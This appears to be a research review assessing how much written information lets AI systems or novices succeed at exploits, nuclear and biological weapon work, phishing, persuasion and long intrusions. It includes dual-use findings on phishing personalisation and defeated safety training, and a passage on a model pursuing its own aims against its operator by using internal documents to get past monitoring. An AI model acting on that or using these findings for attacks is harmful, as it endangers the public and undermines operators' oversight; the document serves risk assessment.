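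Madhavapeddy's list also includes firewall rules of this kind, called virtual patches, and Silvanovich wants vendors to find ways to protect users while they wait for a fix. These rules can reach many sites within hours and don't require anyone to update the software. But a rule may miss a variant of the attack, and it doesn't protect machines that aren't behind the firewall. Paying customers may also get the rule first, as they did with Tutor LMS. A small open-source project may have no such service, and it has to release its fix to defenders and attackers at the same time.

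## Written information and laboratory skill in biological and nuclear weapons

An agent can attack Firefox entirely from a terminal, but anyone who wants a nuclear or biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and people who can work with them. This makes the five conditions under which added text should unlock an ability harder to meet, not just the one about physical handling. People were asking how far written information can take a weapon builder decades before language models existed.

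### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs such weapons for the US government, wanted to know how easily an "Nth" country could follow. According to *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012), the laboratory hired two physicists with recent doctorates and asked them for a credible design based only on public information and computer support. A third physicist later took part.

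The physicists had to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield. They could read only unclassified literature, and the laboratory staff who ran experiments for them could use only open information and techniques. The experiment excluded engineering and fabrication from the start. The physicists still needed security clearances, because US law classified their ideas as soon as they had them.

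After about three person-years of work, the participants had a "credible" design, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents. They learned that a device built to this design would have matched the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) reports the experiment's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. This conclusion goes beyond what was tested, since nobody had obtained plutonium, made a part or detonated anything.

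Even the quality of the design is somewhat uncertain. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicists judged their success partly by the reactions of the people they briefed. Civilian officials were stunned and weapons scientists were unsurprised. But two critics, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote that the laboratory's calculations, which used computer codes the physicists didn't have, disagreed with the physicists' calculations. The government has blacked out so much of this critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. The physicists had no quick way to find out whether their design had a bad mistake.

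The experiment also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the literature added to what the physicists had learned in training. It suggests that public text was roughly enough for people with doctorates in physics to produce a plausible design on paper.

### From a design to a weapon

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a weapon's design is a small part of what its builder needs to know. They define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Documents can carry it anywhere. New groups mostly have to learn tacit knowledge from people who already have it, or work it out again through practice.

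MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium, not turning it into a bomb. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the tacit knowledge would die out with the people who held it, and the weapons would in a sense have been uninvented, even with all the documents still in the archives.

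The main objection is that Los Alamos had to do everything for the first time. Later builders know that a nuclear weapon works, and they can buy instruments and computers that the Manhattan Project had to invent or do without. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so a determined state can evidently acquire or recreate whatever tacit knowledge is required. The argument still holds in a weaker form, in which a newcomer needs years and a large workforce to gain that knowledge but is not shut out for good.

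We can't tell from history how much of that delay is due to tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, gives an incomplete list of what a country needs, and much of it isn't knowledge: uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A country that took 15 years may have spent most of them waiting for material. Researchers can run controlled trials of ordinary laboratory work, though not of bomb-building.

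### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of its funders and gave input on the design but had no authority over it.

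Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that laboratories often use, and measuring RNA. Together the tasks simulate how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

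The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, this comparison is weak evidence either way. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

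The secondary results lean towards the models:

- In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which does pass it.
- People with models succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.
- Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group completed each step, with one exception, which was finishing the DNA task.
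- An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but the trial can't rule out a doubling.

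This trial and the 2024 hacking experiment tested different things, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Fang and colleagues kept the agent fixed and removed the text, whereas the Active Site trial gave both groups access to the whole internet and varied whether they also had a model's help. The internet-only group is more relevant to whether written information is enough. More than half of these novices kept human cells alive using only what they found online, but only about one in 15 completed all three central tasks. Written information can therefore be enough for some laboratory skills, but it rarely was for all three tasks together.

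Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better than written advice can.

### What went wrong for the group with models

Many people took the trial as evidence that a lack of hands-on skill had held the novices back. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans concentrate on the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having passed that step, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the bench work looked like the obstacle.

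The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested both the right materials and wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan in their last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, but according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

Both explanations are partly right. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) finished and 17 still failed. If the 31 who requested materials but ended up with an unworkable plan had received good advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more would have finished, doubling the total. That estimate is probably too high, because people who caught the models' mistakes may also have been better at lab work.

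Wrong information is also a bigger problem in a laboratory than in software exploitation. An agent with a mistaken description of a vulnerability can run the program and soon notice that its behavior doesn't match. A novice who follows bad advice in a laboratory may lose several days before learning that anything is wrong, and may then blame their own technique instead of the advice.

The other laboratory trials are much smaller. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes an Anthropic trial with eight people, which found no evidence that its model helped. It also lists a Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot with five people in each group, whose results favoured AI but were too few to be conclusive. The pilot's participants were employees with no laboratory experience, who had to get bacteria to produce a harmless marker.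 Its report, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), describes skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people, though a trial with ten participants can't test that well.

The UK AI Security Institute is more worried. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure. It also reported that novices with a language model can complete difficult laboratory tasks. That finding is consistent with Active Site's results, in which some novices succeeded with models and some without. To show that the model made the difference, the institute would need to report how many novices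 succeeded without one.

### Why models do so much better on paper

The Active Site trial came about because models were already beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post on behalf of the AI evaluation group METR (2026) by one of the trial's senior researchers. In a trial on written tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

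The multiplier of 4.16 sounds more impressive than the scores behind it, which a commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts at about 5% without models and 17% with them. (The ratio of those scores is 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from the study's statistical model.) Even so, the multiplier's interval starts at 2.63, just above where Active Site's ends, so the benefit was probably larger on written tasks than in the laboratory.

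One reason is that the expert who wrote a test question has already chosen which facts matter and put them in the right terms, whereas a novice with a cloudy flask may not know what to ask or which part of the answer to distrust. Zhang found that models working alone often beat novices working with models, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of what the models could do. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better at the cell task than people who used them less, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture.

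Laboratory evidence is also messier than exam material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* criticizes earlier tests for relying on charts and images selected for scientific papers. Everyday work produces failed experiments and inconsistent observations.

Another difficulty is deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real research projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This resembles the software cases in which a short text reminded a model of something it knew. But whoever wrote the hints already knew the laboratory's decision, and a novice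 working alone would have no such help. The scoring also treats the laboratory's decision as the right one, so a sensible alternative may have earned little credit.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on specialised biology software. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, and many models seemed to do worse with it on one task. The agents often failed because they mishandled data or lost track of the task while working unaided, and the added detail didn't fix those problems.

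Companies still rely heavily on written plans when they assess new models, because laboratory trials take months. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from one of two models. Nobody tested the plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the exercise doesn't capture tacit knowledge, troubleshooting or access to materials. The company is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

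### Models that never read the dangerous parts

The closest parallel to the advisory experiments took place entirely on computers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to hazardous biology from a body of text, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the last stage. The models have 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

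To test what the filtered models hadn't learned, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test whose questions are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on it, so they made versions that are harder to guess. On the version where a model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects didn't drop. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, but this mostly failed.

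Filtering protected much less when the text was in the model's context. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The "closed-book" version gave the tested models only the question, and the "open-book" version added the abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version.

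This experiment was better controlled than the one from April 2024, because the researchers controlled what went into the weights and exactly what text the model was given, and there was no search tool. But it measures much less. The abstract contained the answer, so the model only had to find it and match it to one of the options, whereas GPT-4 had to turn a description into a working attack over 20-odd actions. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no training in following instructions and couldn't have worked as agents. The result shows that a model can use facts that aren't in its weights, but it isn't evidence that a model can gain a skill from text, let alone a laboratory skill.

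Several AI companies filter their training data for safety, but filtering offers little protection against a model that can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may not add much in that case, since a person could use the same search tool and read the same page. Their argument is good when the text is easy to understand, but weaker when the reader needs an explanation. They also tested circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. It stopped models from using abstracts placed in their context, but none of the tested defenses held up against further training combined with text in the context.

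### Whether tacit skill will last as a barrier

The argument that practical skill will remain a barrier rests on laboratory results. Models that outscored virologists on written tests made little measurable difference to novices' laboratory work, and most novices failed even with unlimited attempts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, still lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with laboratory work.

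In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, a term that covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, but needs weeks to months to follow a long procedure reliably and years to diagnose a failure that no document describes. They accept that this diagnostic skill is a real barrier, but argue that a dangerous outcome may not require it. They also note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that thousands of students, many still in high school, compete each year in engineering living organisms.

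Those students had teachers, equipped laboratories and supplies, so their numbers don't show what someone could learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Skills that are easy to learn one by one can still be hard to combine. If a project needs five skills and a novice has an independent 55% chance of acquiring each, the chance of acquiring all five is about 5%. The true figure would be higher, because someone who masters one skill is more likely to master the next. The trial was also easier than a real project, since participants had an equipped laboratory and never had to connect the tasks from start to finish.

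Automation could remove the need for manual skill instead of teaching it. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, describes laboratories where robots take over researchers' most laborious tasks. One belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that an OpenAI model designed experiments for it and refined them using the results. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a routine, harmless procedure 79 times as efficient. The models in these projects had competent execution and reliable results, which the 2025 novices lacked.

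But somebody skilled had to build and maintain each of these laboratories. A customer who sends work to an automated or contract laboratory needs less manual skill but has to tell a company what the work is. The company can ask questions, keep records and refuse the job. As more people use such services, safety will depend less on how hard laboratory work is and more on how well these companies check their customers.

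Skill is also only one of the obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters evidently didn't think that lack of skill alone was holding attackers back. These estimates are opinions, though, and similar forecasters had expected 27% of Active Site's model group to finish, when 5% did.

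### Which of the five conditions hold

| Condition | Software exploit | Nuclear weapon | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can write down the missing item | Usually | Much of the design, less of the engineering | Most procedures, but not all of the judgment |
| Whoever receives it has the component skills | Strong models do | Physicists for the design, a large workforce for the rest | Trained biologists do, most novices don't |
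| Quick checks | Seconds to minutes | No, short of a test or secret computer codes | Often days |
| Cheap retries | Yes | No | Limited by time and materials |
| No physical handling | Yes | Only for the design | Only for planning, or if others do the work |

Building a nuclear weapon meets few of these conditions, and the Nth Country Experiment got as far as it did partly because it left out the stages that don't meet them. Biology is in between. The planning part of Active Site's DNA task met nearly all the conditions, and newer models seem to have improved most on that part.

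Slow retries make success much less likely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, an agent that can retry 50 times will usually succeed. Someone at a laboratory bench who has time for only eight attempts has a 34% chance, and even that assumes they can tell which attempt worked.

Whether the condition about existing skills is met depends on who is using the model. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked users whose work "could support biological weapons development". They were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A trained biologist already has most of the manual skill and can recognise bad advice, so getting a missing piece of information could help them far more than a novice, much as the advisories helped GPT-4 but not the nine weaker models. The Active Site and Los Alamos trials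 recruited only people with little or no laboratory experience, so they can't show how much a model would help someone with more experience.

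## Fraud, persuasion and long operations inside an organisation

A fraudster with an email account needs no laboratory, materials or manual skill. They can start from a staff directory or a social media page, much as someone attacking a program can start from an advisory. Several research groups have compared how AI systems perform with and without such information about people.

### Debates with and without personal data

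In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the US hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

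The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. A positive figure means higher odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's view.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

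GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat ordinary human opponents, but that comparison combines the effects of the data and the model. The odds were 48.7% higher for GPT-4 with the data than without it, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. The original paper called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error and changes the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

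*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalisation had a small effect. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. In some conditions the model received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some versions also used details such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point.

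Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence worked better, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the different prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The prompt contained no facts about the issues, so it acted as a reminder to use what the models had presumably learned about them in training.

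Many of the claims were false. When the prompt asked for facts, 62% of the claims one version of GPT-4o made were accurate, compared with 78% for other prompts. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. A Llama model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make up information.

### Phishing with and without a profile

Phishing uses messages to trick people into giving away access or money, and spear phishing targets a particular person. The largest controlled test of AI-written spear phishing so far took place at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent harmless test emails to 7,741 employees and counted how many clicked a link. An automated system searched the web for each person's email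 address, wrote a short profile from what it found, and used the profile to write an email, at a cost of about three cents per person.

Ten percent of people sent a personalised email clicked, compared with about 4% of those sent a generic one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. But most people who got generic emails had no public information online, and they may differ from colleagues who do. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, who make a fairer comparison group. The table uses the paper's detailed counts of delivered emails and combines two generic emails, one written by AI and one by a person.

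| Public information about the recipient | Clicked an AI-personalised email | Clicked a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| A medium amount | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| A lot | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |

In this comparison, the click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times the rate for generic ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with the AI-written generic email alone, it was 1.5 times as high, which could be due to chance. The personalised emails also had different topics and senders from the generic ones, so personal details may not account for the whole difference.

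Surprisingly, personalisation seems to have helped least, adding almost nothing, for the people with the most public information. They clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, so greater caution probably doesn't explain the result. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it more heavily, kept fewer concrete details and strayed from the profile.

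Skill mattered at least as much as information. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing used the same kind of public information to write emails to 99 people, spending seven minutes on each, and 24 of them clicked. The AI system's click rate with similar material was less than half that. It ran on small open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion weights, and stronger models probably do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports click rates of 54% for both fully automated emails and emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group. Those rates are rough because the 101 participants were split into four groups.

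Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of information more finely. They asked 180 US workers to rate emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. When the emails used only the name of the workplace, people said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. When the emails used the person's name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. The participants knew the emails were fake and only reported what they would do, so these percentages can't be compared with the university's. The personal details were also more accurate than what a web search might find, because the participants had supplied them.

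### Why the findings on personal data differ

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalised persuasion as conflicting. Some of the conflict comes from small samples. The interval in the GPT-4 debates is wide enough to include a very small benefit from personalisation, so their result doesn't contradict the much larger British study.

The kind of information matters too. Knowing someone's employer and current project provides a believable reason to email them, but their age and political party are a weak guide to which argument about school uniforms will change their mind. A person also reveals a good deal about their views in a nine-minute conversation with a model, which may leave less for a profile to add.

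Personal details also have to be right. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Messages tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently raised less money than generic ones, and correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of the experiments. When Francia and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, about a third of the comments on personal details were negative, often because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant noticed that an email was about lesson plans, which that person never writes. Unlike a wrong description of a software flaw, which wastes an agent's time, a wrong personal detail can alert the target to the fraud.

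Finally, the studies measure different things, and changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, the cues that changed an AI assistant's persuasiveness had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it.

### How an attacker knows that it worked

A program that crashes gives an agent a clear signal within seconds, and the agent can restart it and try again. When an agent sends a phishing email, a click is also a fairly clear signal, but silence could mean the recipient deleted the email, never saw it or reported it. Of the people in Francia and colleagues' survey who wouldn't click, between 28% and 37% said they would report the message, depending on how personal it was. One report can alert a whole organisation, and the agent can't undo a recipient's suspicion before trying a different message.

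However, an attacker can try other people. If recipients act independently and click at the university's rates of 10.4% for personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones, ten personalised emails would get at least one click 67% of the time and ten generic emails 45% of the time. With 50 emails, the figures are over 99% and 95%. So if any click in a large organisation is enough, personal information mostly reduces the number of emails the attacker has to send. It matters much more when the attacker needs a particular person to click. After a click, the victim still has to hand something over for the fraud to succeed, and the organisation may have other protections.

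Success is harder to detect in political persuasion because someone has to ask people whether their opinions have changed. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation, then used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. The second model was a rough substitute for the crash that shows a hacking agent has succeeded, but training it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

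Language models already have the basic skill of persuasion. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between the models and humans.

### What an organisation doesn't write down

An intruder who wants to stay inside a company for weeks needs to know how it works, including who normally approves payments, which records staff trust, which they know are out of date, and what would strike them as odd. New employees learn this by watching and asking, and much of it is never written down. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) connects this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that autonomous agents can't access knowledge that depends on interpreting a situation or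 taking part in a group.

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) measured a mild form of the problem. Their employer, Eon, generates a fictional business with thousands of customer records, support requests and recorded calls, and agents answer questions about it. When the question or a document stated every rule needed for the answer, the four strongest models each got 22 to 25 of 27 questions right, provided they could run code.

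The researchers then wrote eight questions whose answers depend on facts that no document states. For example, one customer's contract lists a discount of zero for poor service, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised a discount that depends on how many months had an urgent support request. The correct answer is 15%. The best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models were right in at most six. On the two hardest questions, all the agents together were right once in 84 attempts.

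Eight questions about one invented company are a small sample. The test is also easier than a real intrusion in an important way, because the evidence for every answer was somewhere in the company's systems. A real intruder would sometimes need a fact that people know but nobody has recorded.

A model pursuing its own aims against its operator's wishes would have the same difficulty. Public advisories don't describe how a particular company monitors its AI systems or which warnings its staff tend to ignore, and testing a guess could end the attempt. But the model might have an advantage over an outside intruder, because the company may have given it internal documents and tools for its ordinary work.

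### Handbooks, notes and memory

Written procedures help agents with ordinary tasks, as SkillsBench showed, but the benefit varies a lot. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested security agents that could already use their tools well. They succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts without a set of procedures and templates and in 38 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In one part of the test, agents did worse with a longer set of instructions than with a shorter one, but each set was tried only three times.

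*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared polished instructions with raw records of earlier work. Agents succeeded 59.1% of the time with neither, 61.9% with the instructions and 55.9% with the raw records. The instructions helped mostly by keeping agents to a sensible procedure, while supplying a missing fact accounted for only 4.5% of the cases.

Most long intrusions will have no handbook, so the agent would have to write its own notes. An experiment in a simulated world shows that an agent's performance can depend on such notes. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours exploring and recording what they learned. Almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra building blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes. It then built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals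 didn't change. The design closely resembles that of the 2024 hacking experiment, except that the agent had written the missing text itself.

The useful part of an agent's note is often a location. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that search for ore. Agents whose notes included the ore's location almost always succeeded, while those whose notes predated the discovery did no better than agents without notes. Other useful notes were scripts that agents had written during one task, which made new tasks faster.

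Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested learning from experience on work such as forecasting sales and querying an unfamiliar database. (The benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, the one with invented countries.) Each agent worked through a series of related problems twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh every time. If *s* is its average score with experience, *f* its score when starting fresh and *m* the maximum, the gain is

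(*s* − *f*) / (*m* − *f*),

the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered. The table compares agents that kept a full record of everything so far with agents that kept only their own notes.

| Model | Gain with the full record | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The 25.4% was the best result of any system. All three agents in the table learned something, but two lost part of it when they had to decide what to write down. In an operation that lasts weeks, a full record would eventually outgrow the model's context. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents stick to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

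### How far notes can replace learning

The argument that AI is limited because it can't learn after training is stronger here than for any other attack that needs no physical work, since the agent has to find out the details itself and build on them from one week to the next.

Small failure rates add up over a long operation. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each level. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would get nearly the same results, finishing all five in about 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵). The low scores therefore show how hard it is to get through many stages when each depends on the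 last, but not that the agent failed to learn.

The usual reply is that agents can write their own notes, which experiments partly support. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), agents used procedures that a system had extracted from earlier successful runs, and pass rates rose in all 26 combinations the researchers tried. Using procedures based on its own practice runs, a small model, Qwen3-8B, gained 32.6 percentage points on household games in new rooms, with no change to its weights. This is evidence against the claim that a model with fixed weights can't get better at anything.

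In one set of tasks in the same study, the procedures came from a "teacher" model's runs. They added 17 points on tasks the teacher had always solved, but only 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. Procedures help to repeat a success, but someone has to succeed first and know that they did. That is harder for an intruder, who may not find out for days whether an action went unnoticed.

Notes also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) changed how a tool worked after agents had learned to use it, and the agents then succeeded 46% of the time. When given a hand-written history that included checking the result instead, they succeeded 88% of the time because they copied the habit of checking. This fixed most of the problem, so developers may be able to train the weakness away. It would still matter against a security team that changes passwords and procedures once it suspects something.

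Lessons from one kind of work can also interfere with another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave agents a series of code repairs. Agents with one shared memory did no better than agents that never updated theirs. Sorting the lessons by type of task raised the average score by 0.055 on a 0-to-1 scale. *SkillGLoW* (2026), which groups lessons in a similar way, raised success on new tasks in simulated environments from 73.9% to 83.9%.

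On balance, notes let an agent learn when it otherwise couldn't, but slowly and unreliably. This limits operations that last weeks, but attackers don't always need weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the Zero Energy network in hours, although no security team was watching. None of the memory tests lasted for weeks or included defenders who fight back. A more informative experiment would place the same agent in a simulated company for a month under three conditions: with its memory wiped every day, with its own notes, and with a handbook written by someone who had worked there.

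### The five conditions across every kind of attack

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence so far. They apply to a strong current model or, for physical tasks, a person working with one.

| Attack | Missing item can be written down | Component skills present | Quick checks | Cheap retries | No physical handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit from an advisory or patch | Yes | Yes, for most targets | Yes | Yes, on a private copy | Yes |
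| Using an exploit on unpatched machines | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since the attacker may see little of the target | Across many machines, less so on one | Yes |
| Targeted phishing | Yes, if the details are accurate | Yes | Partly, since clicks are visible but suspicion isn't | Across many people, rarely on one | Yes |
| Political persuasion | Yes, mostly facts the model already has | Yes | No, short of a survey | Yes, with new people | Yes |
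| Weeks inside an organisation | Partly | Partly | Seldom | No, because a failure may reveal the intruder | Usually |
| Biological weapon | Mostly | Trained biologists, few novices | No, often days | Limited by time and materials | No, except for planning |
| Nuclear weapon | Much of the design, less of the engineering | Only in a large workforce | No | No | No, except for design |
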